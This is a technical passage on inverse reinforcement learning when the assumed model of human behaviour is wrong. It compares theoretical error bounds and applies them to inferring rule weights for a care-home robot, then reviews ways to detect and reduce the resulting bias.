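Hong and colleagues assume that a few parameters θ determine the reward function, and that the learner estimates them by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the model by the relative entropy from the person's policy to the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

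Their first theorem is also a negative result. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a demonstrator whose policy is extremely close to the assumed model but whose parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value. This is true even though every observed action is the one the demonstrator is most likely to take.

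In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is close to 0, so she should prefer numbers near 0. However, she irrationally favors a narrow interval around 1, where her probability density is a billion times higher than it should be. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she still picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices. But if the learner sees only one choice and that choice is 1, it infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and the example supports them, because the error depends on seeing a choice that she almost never makes.

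Their main theorem rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. With one parameter, its second derivative is then at most −c. Under this condition,

E‖θ′ − θ₀‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average relative entropy from the person's policy to the model's at θ₀)

where θ₀ holds the true parameters and θ′ the inferred ones. The average is over the states the person visits. The bound is linear in the relative entropy, but it applies to the squared error, so halving the error itself requires a quarter of the relative entropy.

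With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let M(θ) be the average relative entropy at θ, which measures how badly the model fits. The learner chooses the θ′ with the lowest M. Since M is never negative, M(θ₀) exceeds M(θ′) by at most M(θ₀). Under strong log-concavity, M(θ) exceeds M(θ′) by at least (c/2)‖θ − θ′‖². Therefore (c/2)‖θ₀ − θ′‖² is at most M(θ₀). Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity for both the person's true policy and the learner's model, but here it is enough to assume it for the learner's model, where the programmer can check it.

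Hong and colleagues then derived how large the relative entropy can be for two particular biases. If the person has false beliefs about transition probabilities, it is at most

2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

and if she has a different discount factor, it is at most

2|A| R_max |γ_l − γ_d| / ((1 − γ_l)(1 − γ_d))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest absolute value of any reward, and Δ_P is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any action. The learner's discount factor is γ_l and the demonstrator's is γ_d.

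Both limits go to zero as the bias disappears, so the error does too, but for a far-sighted planner the limits are too loose to show much about how large the error is. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the second limit is 200. A model that gives a probability of one in a thousand to something a person always does has a relative entropy of only 6.9, so a limit of 200 rules out almost nothing.

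*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) contains a similar result for people who compare options instead of demonstrating. With suitable settings, the part of the reward error that comes from inaccurate beliefs about hidden states falls with the square root of the inaccuracy. The proof relies on the same kind of curvature condition, strong convexity.

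### Tests on simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested their predictions in three 8-by-4 grids. A goal was worth 3, a closer waypoint was worth 1, and squares of lava could trap the player. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated players underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. Others discounted future rewards too heavily and preferred the waypoint. In all three grids, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small reward errors.

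Another experiment used *Lunar Lander*, where the learner inferred the horizontal position of the landing pad from datasets of 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft, and others had not finished training. The reward error again stayed small when the policy difference was small.

To test with real behavior, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they did not properly account for gravity. The researchers started with a learner that assumed nearly optimal play and gradually mixed the imitated policy into its model. As the imitated policy's share rose, the learner inferred the position of the pad more accurately.

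This test shows that ordinary players' errors can be less damaging than those in the adversarial construction. But the learner's model was moving toward the policy that generated the data, which a researcher with an imperfect theory of human behavior could not arrange. Each experiment also had only one unknown parameter. A learner of rule weights has to separate several, and an error in one weight can offset an error in another, which cannot happen when the only unknown is a landing position.

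### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition, so they can construct two very different reward functions that lead to the same behavior. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single set of parameters, which excludes such pairs. Strong log-concavity also excludes them, because shaping a reward function does not change behavior, so the likelihood is flat in that direction.

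They also measure error differently. If two people have parameters of 0.001 and −0.001, the squared distance between them is only 0.000004, but their STARC distance can be 1. Skalse and Abate object that a small distance between parameters therefore does not guarantee similar preferences, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Both objections are fair, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where strong log-concavity fails. But a learner that already knows which few quantities the person might care about does not need a guarantee that covers every conceivable reward function.

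### Rule weights as a restricted set of rewards

Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the learner considers only some reward functions. In their example, the learner considers only functions that reward a single transition, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal and an error in it does no harm. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that if the set of rewards is unbounded, every policy has infinite worst-case loss over the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, so a worst-case analysis cannot tell good policies from bad ones.

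Rule weights allow far fewer reward functions than these theorems assume. The rest of the argument applies the two groups' definitions to weights, which neither group did. On the product process, the planner's reward for each step is

R = −(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

where cᵢ is 1 if it suspends rule i and 0 if it does not. The maximum penalty for a rule that it can no longer satisfy is also proportional to that rule's weight. In a process with ten states and two actions, an unrestricted reward function can contain 200 different numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. With three rules there are only three weights.

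A shaped reward function is usually not a weighted sum of this kind. Suppose two sets of weights differ by v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. Shaping changes the total reward from a given starting state by the same amount whatever the agent does, and redistribution does not change its expected value at all. The two sets can therefore differ by shaping and redistribution only if

v₁E[Viol₁] + v₂E[Viol₂] + … + vₙE[Violₙ]

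is the same for every policy from a given starting state. In other words, some combination of violations has to be beyond the demonstrator's control.

At the closed door, entering violates the privacy rule once, and a five-step wait violates the bell rule for a discounted total of 4.90. The combination is the same for entering and waiting only if v_P = 4.90v_B, or v_P = 5.85v_B at a door with a six-step wait. Both equations hold only if v_P and v_B are zero, so shaping cannot produce an alternative set of weights for a worker who faces both waits. The proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can cause a large error therefore does not work here.

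It can work if the situations lack variety. If every wait lasts five steps, a worker with weights of 3 on privacy and 1 on the bell behaves exactly like one with weights of 12.8 and 3, because entering is better by 1.90 for both. If the wait were four steps, the first would enter and the second would wait.

When the conflicts are varied enough, small errors in these parameters have small effects. If a demonstrator's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, the inferred privacy weight is 2% too high for five-step waits. For endless waits it is twice the true weight, but this error shrinks to zero as the two discount factors converge. If the demonstrator believes the risk of a fall is 0.2 when it is 0.21, the inferred injury weight is 5% too low. Large mismatches still cause large errors, as with the worker who thinks injuries are ten times rarer than they are. An unlisted rule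 puts the demonstrator's true reward function outside the set, so no bound for the listed weights covers the resulting bias.

### What the learner loses by considering only weights

Restricting the rewards also removes some protection. An unrestricted Boltzmann learner identifies the best action whenever the person takes it most often, because it can adjust the rewards in each state separately. For the worker who noticed the privacy rule on 70% of visits, waiting was the better choice whether the wait was 3 steps or 10, and she usually waited. An unrestricted learner would therefore correctly infer that she prefers to wait in both cases.

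A learner that infers weights must fit both kinds of visit with a single number. Its estimate of about 9.6 implies that entering is the better choice when the wait is 10 steps. Restricting the learner to a small set of weights prevents shaping from distorting the answer, but it also forces a compromise that no longer identifies the worker's preferred action.

The tolerance for a wrong β carries over only if the learner leaves the overall scale of the weights free. Suppose a worker has a privacy weight of 5, a bell weight of 1, and a β of 2. If we ignore discounting, she waits on 98% of visits when the wait is three steps. A learner that assumes a β of 1 and fixes the bell weight at 1 infers a privacy weight of 7 from these visits. If it can instead adjust both weights and sees waits of several lengths, it infers 10 and 2, which gives the correct ratio of 5.

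The negative result, that no false model of an optimal demonstrator is harmless, also holds for an exact minimum-violation planner, because the argument for it does not depend on which reward functions the learner considers. This is another reason to prefer a Boltzmann version of inverse norm conflict resolution.

### Log-concavity for a single choice

Whether the bound from Hong and colleagues applies to rule weights depends on the curvature of the likelihood. Consider one choice between options with fixed outcomes. Option a leads to known violation totals xₐ, one for each rule, so its penalty is w · xₐ, the weighted sum of those totals. With β equal to 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it with probability

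P(a) = exp(−w · xₐ) / Σ_b exp(−w · x_b)

Taking logarithms gives

log P(a) = −w · xₐ − log Σ_b exp(−w · x_b)

The first term is linear in the weights. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so subtracting it leaves a concave function. A single choice between fixed outcomes therefore always has a log-concave likelihood.

The bound also requires the curvature to be at least c, and at the door the curvature is P(wait) · P(enter). This is highest, at 0.25, when the worker is indifferent, and is close to zero when one choice is nearly certain. Suppose all waits are five steps and the learner considers privacy weights from 0 to 10. Then c is about 0.006, and a relative entropy of 0.01 limits the error in the weight to about 1.8. If the learner considers weights up to 20, the same relative entropy gives a limit of about 270, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 20.

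Rare lapses show that this weakness is real. Leave out discounting again, and suppose that a worker with a privacy weight of 20 notices the rule on 99% of visits. The learner sees only 3-step waits, at which the model with her true weight predicts that she practically never enters. To explain the 1% of visits on which she does, the learner infers a weight of

3 + log(0.99/0.01) = 7.6

A change of one percentage point in her behavior reduces the inferred weight from 20 to 7.6. Even if she notices the rule on 99.9% of visits, the inferred weight is only 9.9. The error is harmless when the wait is 3 steps, since weights of 20 and 7.6 both favor waiting, but a robot with a weight of 7.6 would go in when it expected eight steps of ringing.

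Hong and colleagues state their condition for each state separately. With two or more unknown weights, it fails in every state that offers only two options, because a choice between two options can reveal only one combination of the weights. At a five-step wait, for instance, raising the privacy weight by 4.90 and the bell weight by 1 has no effect on the choice. But the argument for unlimited data requires enough curvature only on average over all the states visited, and waits of different lengths can provide it.

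### When later choices also depend on the weights

Log-concavity can fail if the first action leads to another choice. Suppose two residents in neighboring rooms ring their bells, the bell weight is 1, and there is no discounting. The worker can go alone or first fetch a colleague whom one of the residents has invited in. If she goes alone, she can then enter both rooms uninvited, for a penalty of 2w_P, or wait until both residents open their doors, for a penalty of 8 from eight total steps of ringing. Fetching the colleague takes two steps of ringing and leaves one uninvited entry, for a penalty of 2 + w_P.

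The worker does best to go alone if w_P is below 2, because she will enter both rooms, or above 6, because she will wait. Between 2 and 6, she does best to fetch the colleague. A Boltzmann-rational worker who expects to make the best choice later goes alone with a probability of 73% if w_P is 1, 12% if it is 4 and 95% if it is 9. Because this probability falls and then rises as w_P increases, it is not a log-concave function of w_P.

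Hong and colleagues give an example with the same structure. In a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. In such cases, a learner that sees only the first action may choose a weight at the wrong end of the range, and a slight change in its model may move the estimate from one end to the other. The learner can usually tell which end is right if the record includes what the worker does after going alone.

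Another solution is to model whole plans. If the probability of each complete plan is proportional to the exponential of minus its total penalty, all the outcomes are fixed again and the likelihood is log-concave. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a related method that also works when outcomes are uncertain. They study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which is the form that rule weights have on the product process. Their learner minimizes

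V(θ) − θ · φ̄

where φ̄ contains the average feature totals in the demonstrations, and V(θ) is the highest value that a planner with weights θ can achieve when it also values randomness. V is convex because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in θ, so the learner cannot get stuck at a second, worse solution.

Villin and colleagues also prove that if the demonstrator acts on slightly wrong weights, then with enough data the loss from using the learned reward is at most proportional to the demonstrator's own loss. Her own loss is how far her behavior falls short of the best according to her true weights. More demonstrations do not remove this part of the loss. If she is only more or less random than the learner assumes, the loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so a 10% error causes about a hundredth of the loss that a 100% error does.

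This guarantee is more useful for rule weights than one about the distance between parameters, because it limits how badly a robot will act. But it requires one set of weights, close to the true one, that explains the demonstrator's behavior in every environment. The short-sighted worker's behavior does not meet this condition, because a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor infers different weights from her short and long waits.

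## Detecting a mismatch and reducing its effect

The weight inferred from the short-sighted worker's choices changes with the length of the wait. A learner can look for such signs of a mismatch by comparing its assumptions about how people choose with their recorded choices.

### Checks on the existing record

The simplest check compares predicted and observed choices separately for each kind of conflict. Suppose the learner has seen the worker who notices the privacy rule on only 70% of visits, with 50 visits requiring a 3-step wait and 50 a 10-step wait. Its pooled weight of 9.6 predicts the correct total of 70 waits, so an overall comparison would miss the error. But it predicts 50 waits at three steps and 20 at ten, while she actually waits 35 times at each. Chance would normally move the count at ten steps by only three or four, not 15, so the model must be wrong.

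The learner can also refit the weights on parts of the record and see whether they move. Which parts to compare depends on the suspected mismatch:

- Splitting by the length of the wait exposes inattention and short-sightedness.
- Splitting by type of hazard exposes a worker who underestimates falls but not burns.
- Splitting by date exposes one who is still learning how common injuries are.
- Splitting by shift exposes the trainee who copies her colleague when they work together, provided that the record includes the roster.

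If the learner tries twenty splits and treats a one-in-twenty result as suspicious, a correct model will fail about one of them by chance, so the learner needs to confirm a surprising split on new visits. Refitting also can't reveal an error that is the same throughout the record. If a worker underestimates all risks tenfold, the learner will infer the same wrong weight for falls and burns, on every date and shift.

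Predicting conflicts not used for fitting is a stricter test, but only if a whole kind of conflict is set aside. Visits set aside at random come from the same mix as the rest, so a wrong weight that fits the rest usually predicts them too. But a learner fitted only to the inattentive worker's 3-step visits will be badly wrong about the 10-step ones. Setting aside the longest waits can likewise expose a worker who refuses on principle to go in. The test cannot check a kind of conflict that never occurs in the record.

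Finally, the learner can look for choices that no weights make optimal. If one option leads to violation totals x and the other to y, an exact planner chooses the first only if w · x ≤ w · y. Each observed choice adds one such inequality, and a linear program can check whether any weights satisfy them all. Suppose a worker enters when the wait is three steps and waits when it is ten. Without discounting, the first choice requires w_P to be at most 3 and the second requires it to be at least 10. Had she made the opposite choice both times, there would still have been one intrusion, but three steps of ringing instead of ten, so no weights can justify both of her choices.

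A single slip can produce such a contradiction, so the learner should find the smallest number of choices it must discard to remove every contradiction. For the inattentive worker, that number is 30 out of 100, far too many for a person who slips one time in ten. The remaining 70 choices fit any weight above 10, including her true weight of 20. The low β that Bobu and colleagues use as a warning measures the same kind of misfit.

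This check misses any mismatch that some set of weights fits, such as the trainee who copies her colleague on every shift.

### A mismatch that passes every check

These checks also fail to detect an unlisted rule that always accompanies a listed one. If the sleeping roommate is always there, the worker's inflated privacy weight fits every choice in the record. Setting aside another kind of conflict to test the weights does not help either. If a resident's medicine is late, going in still wakes the roommate, so the inflated weight correctly predicts how much lateness the worker will accept.

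### Adding the error to the behavioral model

When a check fails, the learner can include the suspected error in its model and estimate it along with the weights. Adding one unknown, the inattentive worker's probability of noticing the rule, makes her 100 choices more than 10³³ times as probable as under the ordinary Boltzmann model, which is easily enough to justify the addition.

Adding a different unknown would have improved the fit almost as much. Suppose a worker cares almost nothing about privacy but never wakes a sleeping roommate, and the roommate is asleep on 70% of visits. She too waits on about 70% of visits, whether the wait is three steps or ten. The estimated privacy weight is above 10 under the inattention model and near zero under the roommate model, and the record isn't enough to tell which model is right. A much better fit therefore shows that the old model was wrong, but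 not that the new one is right.

Other data, such as a record of when the roommate was asleep, can settle the question. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to estimate people's beliefs before inferring what they wanted. A model of the bias need not be exact, since Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a rough model of the right bias often worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

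### Learning the bias from data

Choosing which bias to model is risky. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

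Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a demonstrator plans, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Its structure imitates the repeated updates of value iteration, but training can change what it computes. To match the demonstrator's behavior, the learner can adjust the network while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the network fixed.

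The learner cannot infer both how a demonstrator plans and what she values from her behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any reward function can explain any behavior, given a suitable way of planning. The proof uses a planner that ignores its rewards and always returns the observed policy. The trainee who copies her colleague on every shift plans this way, so even an unlimited record of her behavior is compatible with any weight she might give to privacy.

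Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. If the learner is given the rewards for some tasks, it uses those tasks to train a network that models the demonstrator's planning. If it is given no rewards, the sole added assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner then trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent before adjusting the network and its reward estimates together.

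They tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five biased ones: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, an agent with a short horizon, one overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one underconfident of this. Each also had a noisy, Boltzmann-rational counterpart. The learner received 8,000 policies, and in the first version it knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward an agent earns by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

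| How the learner models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumed nearly optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

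Learning the demonstrator's bias did better on average than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than the learned networks because it could not account for erratic choices. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than all of these, but they did not test one.

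When the learner adjusted the network and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Without that start, the learner can infer that a person is minimizing the reverse of their true reward, because this predicts the same behavior as maximizing the true reward. Requiring rule weights to be nonnegative prevents this reversal, but the learner could still infer a planner that ignores the weights.

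The same experiments show that choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can select one that infers the wrong rewards. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and measured how often each model predicted the demonstrator's next action, which is a rough measure because several actions are often equally good. For the optimal demonstrator, the version without the near-optimal start was right most often, 72.4% of the time, but its inferred rewards were nearly useless. The exact planner was right only 25.7% of the time, although its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum.

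For a care home, the version with known rewards would require many conflicts in which someone already knows the worker's weights, and it is hard to see where these would come from. The near-optimal version requires less, but it assumes there are no large departures from good planning, which cause the largest errors.

### Asking the demonstrator

A learner that can talk to the demonstrator does not have to rely on her past behavior. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use a model that gives each feature, such as the distance from a laptop, its own attention level. For each feature, the robot compares the variance across about ten demonstrations with the variance in simulated demonstrations by people who pursue the feature and by people who ignore it. It then names the features that the demonstrator has probably neglected, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how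 to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug. They gave new demonstrations after an explanation of this kind, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or with no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when people received the explanation, but fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had no guidance.

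The differences are statistically significant but small, and most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the robot could assume that people had attended to the named feature and give the new demonstrations separate attention levels. When it treated all demonstrations alike, the explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. The three conditions no longer differed significantly when the robot made the same assumption about attention in all of them. The explanation did direct people's attention, though, since those who only watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature.

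The participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered, and the explanation always named the right one, so the study shows that people can act on a correct diagnosis. It does not test whether the robot diagnoses real people correctly, or whether the new demonstrations would reveal that someone really is indifferent to a feature.

The variance test has another weakness when rules conflict. A worker who never notices the closed door enters every time a bell rings, so her intrusions do not vary. The robot would conclude that she had dealt with privacy consistently and would not ask about it. The test assumes that a neglected feature varies freely, but here the bell rule determines whether she goes in. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated, but their method treats the variances as independent.

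#### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations puts the work on a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot ask the person to compare two trajectories. It picks the pair for which the answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one that differs in a neglected feature.

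In simulations, the average gain over ordinary preference learning fell from 13% after five questions to 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding the old estimate for the neglected feature and naming that feature in a sentence each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and each made the other more effective. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but people did not significantly prefer the versions that included it. As in the first study, the robot received the correct list of neglected features. Merker and colleagues concede that errors in diagnosing which features are neglected would carry over into the answers the robot infers.

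When the simulated person attended only to the neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then, if only one feature had been neglected, got worse. The answers showed how to handle that feature but not how to balance it against the others. This matters especially for rule weights, because a rule's priority is such a balance. If a robot asks a care worker to think only about privacy, she will say that no intrusion is better than one, which does not help the robot estimate w_P. The robot has to ask her to weigh one intrusion against a given number of steps of ringing.

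If the worker is sure of her preferences and her limit is between 1 and 64 steps, six such questions can find it by halving the range each time. The questions can also state the length of the wait and the risk of injury, so she does not have to notice or estimate them. But the learner then relies on her saying what she would really want at the door, and neither study tests whether people do so when asked about rules they may feel they ought to respect.

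### Choosing where to watch

If asking is impractical, the learner may still be able to choose the situations in which it observes the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing from a fixed set of environments that share a reward but differ in the effects of actions. The learner first observes the demonstrator in each environment. Once its estimate is reliable, it selects the environment that would add the most information.

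The information in an observation depends on how strongly behavior there would change if the weights changed. For a single unknown weight and a choice between entering and waiting, the gain from one more visit is

P(wait) · P(enter) / (the sum of this product over all earlier visits)

Suppose the current estimate of w_P is 5.4 and the worker is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 1. A 5-step wait gives a product of 0.24, because the model gives both choices a substantial probability. A 15-step wait gives less than 0.0001, because the model predicts that she will almost certainly enter. The learner therefore selects the 5-step wait.

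Villin and colleagues proved that the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, the number of environments does not affect this rate. They tested the method on random environments with 20 states. When the environments differed unevenly, 100 demonstrations chosen this way gave a worst-case loss in new environments about 30% lower than demonstrations collected by visiting the environments in rotation. The improvement was only 7% when the environments differed evenly.

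In a test with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. It often selected mazes with no reachable goal, where the demonstrator's random wandering showed that the non-goal squares were all worth the same. Similarly, an observer can learn something from how a worker behaves in a corridor where no bell rings.

Better selection cannot make up for a missing environment. If the roommate rule is on the list but the roommate is in bed in every available environment, the learner cannot separate the two weights. Villin and colleagues' bound for new environments includes an extra term for such cases, and more demonstrations do not reduce that term.

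The method also selects observations that are informative if the model is right, and these are often poor tests of the model. The 15-step wait barely helps refine an estimate of 5.4, but the inattentive worker would wait there on 70% of visits, and a single such wait would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. If the model is in doubt, the learner should therefore use some of its observations on situations where the model's prediction is nearly certain.

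#### How mistaken the demonstrator may be

Villin and colleagues' guarantee for a slightly mistaken demonstrator requires the single set of weights θ̃ that explains her behavior to be close to her true weights θ. How close depends on three constants:

η B H (H + 1) · ‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ 1

Here η is the constant that measures how consistently she chooses, B bounds the size of the features and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. In the experiments, these were 20, 1 and 100, so the factor in front is 202,000. The theorem then applies only if the two sets of weights differ by at most about 0.000005, although the true weights may have a length of up to 1. The method may well tolerate larger errors in practice, since such bounds are conservative.

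The condition excludes most of the demonstrators in the earlier examples. The trainee consistently acts on a weight of 5.4 instead of 10, which is too far off. The worker who underestimates risk acts as if injuries had one weight when they are uncertain and another when they are certain. The guarantee also excludes people who always take the best action.

### Planning for different dynamics

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that acts in an environment whose transition probabilities differ from the demonstrator's. For example, a robot might learn from staff on a carpeted ward and then work on one with slippery floors. They proved a tight upper bound on the learner's loss in performance, based on the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probability of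 a fall is 0.02 on one ward and 0.2 on the other, the probabilities of falling and of not falling each differ by 0.18, so the sum is 0.36.

One algorithm has the learner plan against an imaginary opponent that sometimes chooses the learner's action and tries to do as much harm as possible. The learner therefore avoids plans that work only if everything goes as expected. In tests, the algorithm performed more steadily than the standard one under mismatched dynamics, but it was too cautious when the mismatch was small.

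A robot that plans against an opponent is cautious because it treats unlikely harms as more likely. Suppose it can carry hot soup straight past a resident or take a detour that adds two steps. Each extra step has a weight of 1, and an injury from a spill has a weight of 200. If a spill has probability 0.001, the direct route has an expected penalty of 0.2, compared with 2 for the detour. If the robot plans as though an opponent will cause a spill with probability 0.05, the direct route's penalty rises to 10 and the robot takes the detour. The detour is sensible on a ward where spills are twenty times as common, because the direct route's expected penalty there is 4, but on the original ward it wastes two steps on every trip. Someone therefore has to decide how strong the opponent should be.

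The algorithm protects the robot's performance but is not designed to recover correct weights. It is also meant for a demonstrator who knows her own environment, so it does not directly cover a worker who is wrong about the risks on her ward. If she wrongly thinks falls are rare, the robot can plan cautiously and still give injuries too little weight.

### Acting on several weights at once

A learner that cannot identify a single weight can choose an action that is acceptable under all the plausible weights. For example, it can calculate how much worse each action is than the best action under each plausible weight, then pick the action whose largest loss is smallest.

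Suppose the inattentive worker's record gives a weight of 3.85 from short waits and 10.85 from long ones, and the robot treats both as plausible. It faces a 5-step wait, again without discounting. If the lower weight is right, waiting loses 5 − 3.85 = 1.15. If the higher weight is right, entering loses 10.85 − 5 = 5.85. The robot waits because the possible loss is smaller, and this is what the worker would want.

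With a 10-step wait, the robot enters instead, because waiting could lose 6.15 and entering only 0.85. But the worker's true weight is 20, and by her standards the intrusion loses 10. The robot was cautious only about the weights it considered, which did not include 20.

The set should therefore include weights from different behavioral models as well as from different parts of the record. For the inattentive worker, the weights range from nearly zero under the roommate model to well above 10 under the inattention model. With so wide a range, each action the robot considers could often be badly wrong. The robot also has no safe default when rules conflict, since waiting leaves a resident without help. Calling a member of staff is the better choice when the plausible weights lead to different actions and there is time.

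### Matching checks and data to the mismatch

The most useful extra data depend on which assumption has failed. In the table, "none" means that the mismatch can pass all the checks on the existing record.

| Mismatch | Typical distortion | Revealing check | Useful extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes overlooks a rule | Weight too low, especially after short waits | Refit by length of wait | Waits so long that she would enter even when attentive |
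| Never notices a rule | Weight close to zero | None | Visits after a reminder |
| Never breaks a rule, whatever the cost | Weight only as high as the conflicts seen require | Predict the longest waits from shorter ones | Comparisons that involve more extreme conflicts |
| Copies a colleague | The colleague's weight | Refit by shift, if she sometimes works alone | Shifts on her own |
| Follows an unlisted rule that applies only sometimes | Weight too high or too low, depending on the mix of visits | Look for choices that no weights explain | A record of when the rule applies |
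| Follows an unlisted rule that always accompanies a listed one | Weight of the listed rule absorbs the other | None | Visits on which only one of the two rules applies |
| Misjudges risks | Weight too low if she underestimates them, too high if she exaggerates them | Refit by type of risk, if she misjudges some more than others | Choices with certain outcomes, or choices after she learns the true risks |
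| Looks only a short way ahead | Weight too high if it is set against a lasting violation, too low for a delayed one | Refit by length and delay | One-step conflicts alongside longer ones |
| Puts off what she planned to do | No weight fits both the plan and the action | Look for choices that no weights explain | Signs of commitment, such as asking a colleague to answer the bell |
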